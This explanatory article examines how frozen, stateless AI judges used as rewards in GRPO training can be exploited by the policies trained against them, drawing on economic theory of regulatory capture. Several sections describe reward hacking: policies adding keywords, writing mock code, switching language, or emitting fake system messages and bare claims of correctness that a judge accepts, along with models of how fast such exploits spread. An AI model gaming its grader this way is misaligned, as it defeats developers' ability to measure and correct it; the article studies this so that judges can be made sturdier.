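# Asymmetric memory between stateless AI judges and the policies trained against them

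## What a judge forgets and what a policy keeps

An AI judge is a language model that grades the answers of another language model. Developers use judges where no program can check an answer, such as a counselling reply or a short story, and sometimes where a program could check it but would reject correct answers in an unexpected form. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary kind of judge as a function that takes an answer and some supplied context, such as a marking scheme, and returns a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to compare finished models and as rewards during training. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, changes with each batch of verdicts. The judge usually stays the same throughout training, and it grades each case with no memory of earlier ones.

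### One training step

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems. Each step begins with a batch of prompts. For every prompt the policy samples a group of answers, say eight, which differ because the sampling involves chance. The training program passes the answers to the judge one at a time, and the judge returns a score for each. One attempt at one task, followed by one score, is an episode. The program then compares each score with the average for its group:

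advantage of an answer = its score − the mean score of its group

Suppose the judge gives 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, and accepts two of the eight. The mean is 0.25, so the two accepted answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the other six have −0.25. The program then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to any text, so that answers with a positive advantage become a little more probable and those with a negative advantage a little less. Most versions limit how far a single update can push the policy, and some add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of it. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of prompts.

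The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes rare successes count for more. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5, while seven accepted answers have about 0.35 each. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the judge was right. If one of the two accepted answers is nonsense, it earns the same +0.75 as the good one, and the policy becomes more likely to produce similar nonsense. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, that GRPO will amplify a grader's mistaken approvals along with its correct ones.

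When this goes far enough that the policy raises the judge's score without improving, or while worsening, what the developers wanted it to measure, researchers call it reward hacking. The term doesn't imply intent, because training updates reinforce high-scoring outputs whether or not the policy has any idea that a judge exists. Detecting reward hacking requires a reference judge, meaning a stronger evaluator or an answer key that never contributes to the reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a rule-based answer checker hidden from the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) had no answer key for counselling or fiction, so it tracked outside benchmarks and treated a drop in benchmark results while the score rose as the sign of hacking.

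### Three places where memory can lie

A language model such as the policy can carry information in its context or its weights, and people can keep records outside it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, divides memory in much the same way.

The text in front of a model lasts only as long as the call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for programs that call the company's Claude models, explains that the interface is stateless by default: to continue a conversation, the caller sends the whole history again with each request. The caller can even write the model's earlier replies itself. What looks like a model remembering a conversation is a program handing it a transcript. (A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the transcript for a few minutes between requests, but that is still a record outside the model.)

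A model's weights persist from call to call, and only training or direct editing changes them. Every copy of the model starts with the same weights. Logs, such as a file of past answers, a database of verdicts, or a list of known failures, also persist for as long as someone keeps them.

Some of these places are easier to inspect than others. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms for language models, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores as the easiest to audit, because an operator can trace where an item came from, correct it, delete it and prove the deletion. They rate memory inside the model as the hardest. Removing one unwanted lesson from the weights may require another round of training, which could affect everything else the model has learned.

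Neither the judge nor the policy has earlier cases in its context. During training, the policy receives each prompt without a transcript of its previous answers or a list of previous verdicts. It also has no record of which episode pushed it towards which habit.

The asymmetry arises because each verdict helps update the policy's weights but leaves the judge's unchanged. By the three-hundredth step, all the earlier steps have shaped the policy, while the judge still computes exactly the function it computed at the start. The policy has become more likely to produce whatever scored well, but the people running the training can hardly read that change off the weights. They can read their own logs quite easily, but a log doesn't affect verdicts until someone shows its contents to the judge or trains the judge on them.

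### The imbalance in numbers

Even a small experiment can use tens of thousands of verdicts. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Each step used 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt, so the judge gave 256 verdicts per step and 76,800 over 300 steps. The program passed the judge only the policy's marked final result or, where there was none, the last 1,000 characters of the answer.

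Baldo and colleagues used 32 prompts with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step, and ran for 200 steps, for a total of 102,400 scored answers. No judge call in either experiment contained more than one answer.

Large runs go well beyond this. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 10,400 steps of 512 answers for the company's first reasoning model, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek-AI graded them with simple rules. It avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks because it found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power. For the later model, it used learned preference scores on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with those scores risked reward hacking.

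The totals overstate how much a policy can learn about its judge. Each accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 76,800 verdicts carry less than ten kilobytes, and a good part of that is about mathematics rather than the judge. Groups in which every answer gets the same score add nothing. Still, the policy can retain far more than the judge, which retains nothing.

Some faults are also visible only across many replies. When Baldo and colleagues trained on the preference score alone in the counselling experiment, the share of replies that opened with one particular filler word grew from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, but opening most replies that way is a fault, and a judge that receives one reply at a time can't measure how often it happens.

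### Stateless and frozen

A stateless judge receives only the current case and carries nothing over from earlier ones. A frozen judge keeps the same weights and instructions throughout a training run. These properties often occur together, as they did in the judges in the mathematics experiment. Writers often conflate them, but a judge can have either one without the other.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, built a training loop with a stateless judge that scores each pair of task and answer separately. The judge's weights stay fixed while the other models train, and between rounds the researchers retrain it on fresh pairs of answers. They label which answer in a pair should be better from how each was produced, without using the judge's own scores. Shao and colleagues had already described a variant of GRPO that keeps retraining the scoring model on the policy's latest answers,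 mixed with 10% older data, because an old scorer may not be good enough for a policy that has since changed. A second arm of the filler-word experiment updated the judge's list of penalties instead. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent answers and could add a penalty for a bad habit it noticed, and the judge then applied the current list to each answer separately.

These judges are stateless only between updates, when each call starts with no memory of earlier ones. Each update leaves a trace of past answers in the judge's weights or instructions, so information does accumulate there, but occasionally and in steps.

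The reverse case is a frozen judge that keeps records between evaluations. A survey by You et al. describes judges that store earlier evaluations as a pool of failures or a set of critique templates and consult them on later cases. Such a judge's weights and instructions could stay fixed for a whole run while its verdict on the same answer changed between its first case and its thousandth, because its records had grown. The survey found few such systems. Most agent-style judges keep a short buffer of findings within one evaluation and drop it afterwards.

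Frozen judges and stateless judges help a policy in different ways. A frozen judge doesn't change during training, so an answer it wrongly accepts at step 10 will also be accepted at step 200. A stateless judge keeps no record of earlier answers, so it is no more likely to detect a trick the two-hundredth time than the first. Fixing one of these weaknesses may not fix the other.

### Random and systematic error

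A stationary target is useful to a policy only if the target's errors have a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, the chance of a wrong verdict does not depend on anything else about the question or the answer. The error is systematic if that chance also depends on something else, such as the answer's format, its language or a particular word.

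GRPO copes fairly well with random error, and a little algebra from Gupta and Joshi shows why. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, and let *m* be the share of good answers that it rejects. Then

expected score = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × *t*

where *t* is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Take a judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. A good answer can expect 0.9 and a bad one 0.3. Every answer in the group shares that 0.3, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. What remains is a gap of 0.6 where a perfect judge would give 1. The signal is weaker, but it points the right way as long as *f* and *m* add up to less than 1. And no style of bad answer does better than any other style, so there is nothing for the policy to find.

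Random error still lowered final accuracy, as well as slowing progress, in some runs with a fixed training budget among the 58 studies. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

When a judge's errors are systematic, its false-positive rate varies with the kind of bad answer. The rate may be close to zero for most bad answers and close to one for those with a certain feature. A kind of bad answer that the judge systematically accepts is a blind spot. An answer of this kind scores above the group's mean whenever the other answers in the group score lower on average, and the update then makes it more common.

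Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting faults in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker and training two small models on sums with decimals. Moderate random error delayed learning and left the final performance about the same. Systematic false positives did worse damage:

- When the checker accepted wrong answers that came close to the right one, its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and learning stalled below the level of the clean run.
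- When it accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word, the models mostly added the word and did the sum properly anyway, and progress levelled off early.
- When the keyword was one associated with programming, the models took to writing mock code with an arbitrary number as its output. Accuracy fell almost to zero.

The checker's average error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. When the researchers halved the zone of "close enough" answers so that it covered only one side of the true value, the checker initially made fewer mistakes, but training ended up worse. This was probably because the one-sided reward pushed the models towards systematic over- or underestimates.

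Policies can also learn to avoid mistaken rejections. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved after a long delay. This outcome was relatively harmless, but it shows how readily policies learn patterns in the grader that are unrelated to the task.

These faults were planted in a rule-based checker on an easy task. They show what a learnable error can do, but not how often real judges have one that a policy will come across. That depends partly on exposure, which is how often the policy produces the bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

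When this problem develops slowly in human overseers, economists call it regulatory capture. The regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated party instead of the public, and accounts of how this happens rely heavily on repeated dealings between people who remember one another. A stateless judge carries nothing from one case to the next, so gratitude or the prospect of a later favour can't influence its decisions. But each training step changes the policy according to what the judge accepted, and a frozen judge has the same blind spots every time. One-sided memory may therefore prevent capture, or it may replace it with something else.

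## How regulators are captured through repeated dealings

Most economic accounts of capture begin with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. He argued that industries usually seek out the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry might want the state to give it money, limit new competitors, act against rival products, and fix prices. Limits on competitors can be worth more to an industry than money. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. Stigler explained that refiners would have had to share the cash with every new firm that entered the business. Railways wanted protection from trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000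 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

In exchange for these benefits, industries provide votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can easily pay a congressman by sending work to his law firm. Voters rarely resist because no single policy costs any of them enough to be worth studying.

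Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fifty-year reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Stigler found that state weight limits on trucks roughly followed the interests of farmers and railways, but he conceded that his results on occupational licensing were not robust. He also said little about what makes either side keep the bargain once the other has delivered.

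### The supervisor in the middle

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models the problem with three levels. A principal, such as a government or a factory owner, can't observe what an agent is doing, and so hires a supervisor who can observe something about the agent's work and report on it.

In one of Tirole's examples, the agent is a worker who makes parts, and the supervisor is an engineer who checks a sample for faults. If the principal can see every payment, the problem is easy to solve. The principal pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and can then base the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

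Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker 100. He would pay up to 100 to prevent it, and an engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by hiding the faults, so any payment between 0 and 100 leaves both better off. In this example, the principal learns nothing at any price and would do better not to hire an engineer. The example is extreme, because a principal who can later observe something related to the true quality of the parts can tie the engineer's pay to it. In later models, principals can also deter collusion by paying supervisors for damaging information.

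Tirole drew part of his evidence for such coalitions from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told their superiors little.

No court will enforce a deal to falsify reports, so the parties need another way to enforce it. Tirole argued that long relationships help them do so, and that the resulting danger of collusion explains why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. Much of the later literature assumed that the parties could enforce their side deal. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) dropped that assumption and derived capture from the repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. The extent of capture depends on how much the firm, the regulator and the politicians above them care about the future, and on what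 each of them knows. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), Martimort aimed to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time.

### Why a bribe needs a next time

A simple model of the deal shows why repetition matters. At the start of each round, a firm pays an official *b*. She then decides whether to grant a favour whose effort or risk is as bad for her as losing *c*, where *c* is less than *b*. In a single round, she does best to keep the money and refuse, since *b* is more than *b* − *c*. The firm can predict this, so it pays nothing.

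Now suppose the rounds continue indefinitely, and the firm keeps paying for as long as she delivers but stops for good the first time she refuses. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value to her today of one unit of money in the next round. Granting the favour every time is worth *b* − *c* now and in every later round, which adds up to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ). Refusing is worth *b*, once. She therefore grants the favour if

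(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/*b*

Suppose a firm offers a regulator a bribe of 10 each period for a favour that costs her 4, and stops paying if she takes the money and refuses the favour. She complies if δ, the weight she gives the next period's payoff relative to the current one, is at least 0.4. At δ = 0.9, the continuing relationship is worth 60 to her, compared with 10 for taking the money once and refusing.

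Suppose next that after each round there is a probability ρ that a transfer separates the pair for good, and that her next partner knows nothing of her past. Whatever she earns with the next partner will be the same whether or not she cheated the old one, so it drops out of the comparison. A future payment from the present firm now counts only if the two are still together, so δ shrinks to δ(1 − ρ):

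δ(1 − ρ) ≥ *c*/*b*

With the same bribe and favour, and δ = 0.9:

| Chance of separation, ρ | δ(1 − ρ) | Value of complying | Value of refusing | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 10.9 | 10 | Yes, barely |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 9.4 | 10 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 | No |

It therefore takes quite a lot of rotation to stop a patient official from delivering the favour. The firm can also respond with a larger bribe. At ρ = 0.6 a bribe of about 11.1 would restore the deal, and at ρ = 0.9 it would take about 44.4. Partial rotation therefore raises the bribe required, and stops corruption only where the favour is worth less to the firm than that bribe. At ρ = 1 the left-hand side is zero, so no bribe is large enough.

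A judge that keeps no memory of past cases belongs in the bottom row of the table. The same weights will grade the policy's next answer, but each call ends with its verdict, so the policy cannot later reward or punish a call that granted it a favour.

Forgetting alone is not enough to prevent capture, because it is the firm that has to remember whether the official complied, so that it knows whether to keep paying. An official with amnesia might go on complying if she still wanted next year's money and knew that the firm kept good records. A stateless judge has neither a memory of past dealings nor a stake in future ones. The argument would be weaker for a judge whose training had left it with preferences about what happens in other calls.

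### What happens when officials rotate

In June 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in the parts of its administration most exposed to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, mostly with students. In each session, nine players acted as firms and nine as officials, although the instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

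In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of 2 talers. If she accepted, she received three times the amount. She then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. The corrupt option also took 3 talers from each of the other 16 people in the session, so together they lost more than the pair could gain. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned. The corrupt option paid the official 6 talers less than the honest one, but accepting a bribe of 6 gave her 18. If she then chose the corrupt option, she and the firm each finished the round with 48 talers.

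Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new players, whom the software re-matched at random every round. The new players met the same partner again about one round in three, but they had no way to recognise one another.

| | Fixed pairs | Random re-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official chose the corrupt option | 43.3% | 14.3% |
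| Average earnings per player per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

When paired with strangers, firms offered less than in fixed pairs, and officials did the favour less often after an offer, though they rejected offers about as often. The drop in favours was clear overall but weaker when Abbink compared offers of similar size. In fixed pairs, firms offered on average 3.43 talers more after a favour than after an honest decision. With strangers the gap fell to 1.20 talers. The remaining gap probably reflects what firms had learned about officials in general, since they could no longer reward a particular one. The fixed pairs came from earlier sessions, so Abbink did not assign players to the two conditions at random, but the software was the same and the instructions differed only in how they described the matching. Abbink published the experiment in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption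 policy* (2004).

The formula does not fully explain these results. Officials did the favour in 43% of rounds in fixed pairs, and in 14% even with strangers they couldn't identify, but there should have been no bribery in either condition if everyone were purely selfish. The players knew that the game would end after round 30. A selfish official would refuse in the last round, so the firm would offer nothing, which would leave her no reason to comply in round 29, and so on back to the start. Some people return a favour even when they expect no further dealings. Abbink notes that people often repay trust in anonymous one-off games too, and that cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee over a single decision about where to hold the Games.

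Later experiments reproduced part of the result. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to repay a bribe from a stranger than one from a regular partner. German firms seem to have expected this, and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The effect was not statistically significant among the Chinese firms.

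Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took the money. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and so made fewer harmful decisions. This is nearly the reverse of the Bonn experiment, where offers fell and rejections stayed the same. Firms went on offering bribes that officials rarely took, which Fisar and colleagues found consistent with a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes.

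The consistent finding is that officials did less for firms they did not know. The fall in bribe offers is less consistent. In the simple theory, rotation works by tempting officials to take the money and refuse the favour. But rotation also reduced corruption among officials who had committed in advance and couldn't do this. Long relationships must therefore also support bribery in some other way, perhaps by reassuring each side that the other won't report it.

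### Firms that stay and officials who leave

Even without a rotation policy, officials change jobs and retire, while a large firm may deal with the same agency for decades. Game theorists describe this as a long-run player facing a series of short-run players, each of whom plays once and cares only about that round. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) shows which outcomes such games can sustain.

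Their opening example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. When a short-run player faces a long-run player, cooperation can last only if the short-run player moves first. He cooperates because the long-run player would punish him at once for cheating, and she cooperates because cheating would spoil her dealings with everyone who comes after him. If he moves second, or if both move at the same time, he cheats because she can't punish him afterwards. She expects this and cheats too. When both players are long-run, cooperation is possible in any order.

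In the bribery deal above, the official moves second, after she has been paid. If she is a short-run player, she will always refuse to do the favour, however patient the firm is. Suppose instead that the firm pays only after receiving the favour. Then only the firm has a promise to keep. If the favour is worth *g* to the firm and the reward costs it *w*, the same algebra as before shows that the firm pays when its own discount factor is at least *w*/*g*. For a favour worth 20 and a reward of 5, that threshold is only 0.25. The official accepts as long as *w* covers her cost.

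This works only if later officials find out when the firm breaks its word. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that everyone knows all previous play. In real corruption people hide the payments, and De Chiara and Schwarz built their model of capture around that difficulty. In each round of the model, a new expert joins the agency and looks for evidence that the firm's product is unsafe. Without such evidence, the policymaker's best choice is to approve the product, so an expert who finds some can help the firm by keeping quiet. The firm can reward him later with a secret payment or a job.

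Jobs influence regulatory experts better than bribes do because later experts can see who was hired. A firm that hires the experts who went easy on it shows their successors that leniency is rewarded, without making an explicit offer. If anyone objects, the firm can say it hired the person for their skill. Later experts can't see a secret bribe, and a public one could prompt an investigation and overturn the decision it bought. De Chiara and Schwarz therefore recommend barring experts from joining the firm only when they reported no evidence against it. This removes the reward for silence while letting other experts take their knowledge to industry.

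Some evidence from outside the model supports this. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose work De Chiara and Schwarz summarise, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The gap narrowed when outside events, such as a recession, made hiring less likely, and the patents granted to those firms later received fewer citations. But firms also hire regulators because those regulators are good at their jobs. Kempf found that the more accurate credit-rating analysts at Moody's were more likely to move to the banks whose securities the agency rated.

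Reputation depends on the same kind of record. Fudenberg and colleagues describe results by Fudenberg and Levine for games in which short-run players think there is a small chance that the long-run player will always behave in a particular way. A patient enough long-run player can then do about as well as if she had committed in advance to the best of these behaviors. For instance, a firm that always rewards lenient officials can make each new official expect a reward, even if it had little credibility at first.

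None of this can happen if the short-run players see no history, because a firm that has rewarded a thousand officials then looks exactly like one that has rewarded none. A frozen, stateless judge likewise sees none of the policy's history. It also moves second, giving its verdict after reading the answer. A judge that keeps records could at least see how the policy had behaved before.

### Channels that do not need memory

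Economists and political scientists use "capture" for several ways of influencing a regulator, which differ in what the regulator has to retain from one case to the next.

| Channel | What the regulator must carry between cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated bribes | An expectation of later payments and a stake in receiving them |
| A promised job | Knowledge of how the firm treated earlier officials, and a career in which to collect |
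| Returning an old favour | Memory of the favour |
| Threats | Awareness of the threat, and something to lose later |
| Returning a favour within the same case | Nothing |
| Dependence on the firm's information | Nothing |
| An outlook shared with the industry | The outlook itself, but no record of past dealings |

Threats influence regulators much as promised jobs do. Stigler observed that a politician who denies ten large industries their subsidies can expect all ten to work to elect a more obliging successor. The threat works only on politicians who want to stay in office after the next election.

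When a regulator depends on a firm for information, capture doesn't require a promise of future reward. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator that must tell a political principal what type of firm it is dealing with. Finding this out independently takes considerable effort, so the regulator passes on the firm's own signal, which is less accurate but takes no effort to obtain. The regulator benefits from the saved effort in the same case.

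Regulators can come to share an industry's outlook without making any deal with it. Agencies that oversee a technical industry often recruit from it because few other people understand the work, and the recruits may already see things the industry's way before they meet anyone from the firms they will regulate.

Both of these channels could affect an AI judge that remembers nothing. A judge trained on much the same text as the policy may find the same things convincing, and that tendency is already in its weights when it judges its first case. The judge may also depend on the policy for information, as in the mathematics experiment by Lyu and colleagues, where the judge saw only a short extract of what the policy wrote.

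## How training finds a judge's errors

Training can find a judge's blind spots even if the judge and the policy don't cooperate or share an outlook. An exploit is a bad answer of a kind that the judge tends to accept. To learn an exploit, the policy must first produce it by chance, because an update can reinforce only answers that the policy has sampled. The judge must then accept it, and must accept exploits of that kind more often than it accepts the other answers in the group, because the training program subtracts the group's mean from every score.

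Whether training reinforces an error also depends on how the policy's other answers to the same prompt score. Suppose a judge accepts half of all empty answers, regardless of the prompt. On a hard prompt, where the judge accepts 20% of what the policy writes, an empty answer scores on average 0.3 above the mean, so training makes it more common. On an easy prompt, where the judge accepts 80%, an empty answer scores on average 0.3 below the mean, so training makes it rarer.

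### A growth equation

Suppose the policy gives only two types of answer. A share *p* of its answers are exploits, which the judge accepts at rate *a*. The rest are ordinary attempts, some right and some wrong, which the judge accepts at rate *h*. The mean acceptance is then

*q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*

and the exploit beats this mean by *a* − *q*, which works out as (1 − *p*)(*a* − *h*). If the exploit's share grows in proportion to its current size and to its lead over the mean, then

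d*p*/d*t* = η*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *h*)

where η is the speed of learning. This is a two-type case of the replicator equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, took that equation from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how strategies with above-average payoffs spread through a population.

The sign of *a* − *h* decides whether the exploit spreads or dies out. The starting share affects only how long this takes. Rearranging the equation shows that the log-odds of an exploit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise by the same amount, η(*a* − *h*), at every step. An exploit that starts at a share *p*₀ therefore makes up half of all answers after

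*t* = ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀) / (η(*a* − *h*))

For example, if a judge accepts 90% of exploits and 20% of ordinary answers, and η is 0.1 per step, the log-odds rise by 0.07 per step.

| Training step | Share of an exploit that starts at 1% | Share of an exploit that starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 92% | 10% |
| 150 | 99.7% | 78% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 99% |

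The first exploit reaches half of all answers at about step 66 and the second at about step 132. Making an exploit a hundred times rarer only doubles the number of steps needed. If real training worked this way, rarity would give very little protection.

### Why rare exploits may grow more slowly

In the equation above, an exploit's log-odds rise equally fast however rare it is, but in real training they rise mainly when the policy produces the exploit. If 0.01% of answers use the exploit and each step samples 256 answers, that happens about once every 39 steps. Hennes and colleagues showed that the standard policy-gradient update contains an extra factor of the action's own probability, so a rare action's probability grows slowly even when its reward is high.

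Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the corresponding law for GRPO with two types of answer. Applied to exploits, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, it reads

d*p*/d*t* = η[*p*(1 − *p*)]²(*a* − *h*)

The direction still depends only on *a* − *h*, but for a rare exploit the wait is now close to 1/(*p*₀η(*a* − *h*)). The exploit that starts at 0.01% of answers takes about 93 times as long to reach half of them as the one that starts at 1%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also distinguishes ordinary gradient ascent, which only resembles the replicator equation, from a variant called natural gradient ascent, which reproduces it exactly.

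The two laws predict that the same exploits will grow, but at very different times. Both are crude. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned on one prompt can spread to others, and neither equation includes this. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training as the largest gap in the field.

### Testing which exploit comes first

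Lyu and colleagues tested whether measurements made before training can predict which exploit a policy will find first. They used 14 kinds of exploit published by other researchers, including bare punctuation, gibberish, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages. They submitted a fixed example of each kind to seven judges as the answer to each of 471 mathematics problems, which gave them a false-positive rate for each judge on each exploit.

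Measuring propensity was harder, because the policy almost never produced these answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds. So before training with the judge, Lyu and colleagues took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with exploits, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. They made three versions of the policy, varying the mix so that each kind of exploit made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. They then sampled each version 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure how often it produced each exploit.

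Multiplying the two rates gives each exploit's exposure. Lyu and colleagues report it per training step, as the expected number of rewarded exploits among 256 answers at the start of training.

The experiment had 36 main runs, 33 with seeded policies and three with unseeded controls. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice each. Exploitation counted as having begun when the share of wrong answers of one kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

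| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it named the first exploit, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 2 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had the highest product of false-positive rate and propensity, but not the highest value of either one alone.

False-positive rate alone did nearly as well as exposure at the coarser task of telling exploits that took off from those that didn't. In pairs with one of each, drawn from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure gave the higher score to the exploit that took off 97% of the time, compared with 94% for false-positive rate and 85% for propensity. A score that treated less accurate judges as riskier was right only 38% of the time, worse than chance. In one comparison of two related judges, the more accurate judge was exploited on hard problems in all three versions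 of the policy, while the less accurate judge was exploited in only one.

Lyu and colleagues compared the measures more directly in six further runs. They seeded only two exploits in each run, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In one run, the policy produced the first exploit 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted 61% of those answers, while the figures for the second were 0.6% and 90%. The policy took up the first exploit, which had the higher exposure, before the second. The predictions based on exposure, which the researchers had recorded before training, were correct in all six runs.

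### How long the search takes

In the main runs, each exploit that took off had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before its onset. That is a fairly narrow range, and it suggests a simple way to estimate the delay. If a policy produces an exploit in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts half of those, a step with 256 answers contains

256 × 0.04 × 0.5 ≈ 5 rewarded exploits

If onset takes 500 of them, it will come after roughly 100 steps.

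This overestimates the delay somewhat, because the exploit becomes more common along the way. In the main runs, the first exploits collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate. Lyu and colleagues found that the step of onset was proportional to exposure raised to the power −1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. Their fitted line gives an onset at about step 52 in this example.

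This is much closer to the law of Rad and colleagues than to the replicator equation. Under their law, each rewarded exploit raises the log-odds by a similar amount, so onset takes a similar number of rewards, and a rare exploit takes longer to reach that number. Lyu and colleagues also checked the logarithmic prediction directly. They divided the logarithm of one over the propensity by the gap between the exploit's false-positive rate and the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers. This quantity had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the step of onset, compared with −0.84 for exposure (negative because more exposure means an earlier onset).

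With only 14 onsets, the difference between those correlations is not decisive. The exploits also covered a narrow range, since every one that took off in the main runs had started at 0.75% of answers or more. The five-point threshold makes the comparison less clear too, because an exploit that starts at 4% has to slightly more than double to cross it, while one that starts at 1% has to grow at least sixfold. Even the replicator equation would therefore predict a noticeably later onset for the rarer exploit.

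The difference matters most for exploits far rarer than any that Lyu and colleagues seeded. For the two exploits in the earlier table, with a false-positive rate of 90%, the fitted line puts onset at about step 120 for the one that starts at 1% and about step 13,700 for the one that starts at 0.01%. The second number is a rough guide at best, because it extrapolates far beyond the data. If it is even approximately right, rarity gives real protection in a run of a few hundred steps and much less in a run of ten thousand, about the length of the first DeepSeek-R1 run. Larger batches weaken the protection further because they contain more exploits per step.

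### Hard prompts

The policies started using exploits only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the untrained policy solved them in eight attempts, counting one or two successes as hard and five to seven as easy. They then compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, exploitation began on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened.

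The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems. In the first ten steps they accepted 14.7% of all exploits on both sets. What differed was the value of each acceptance. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an accepted answer in a group of eight with acceptance rate *q* has an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The formula gives 1.87 for an acceptance rate of *q* = 0.2 and 0.70 for *q* = 0.64. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems, where it was often the only success in its group.

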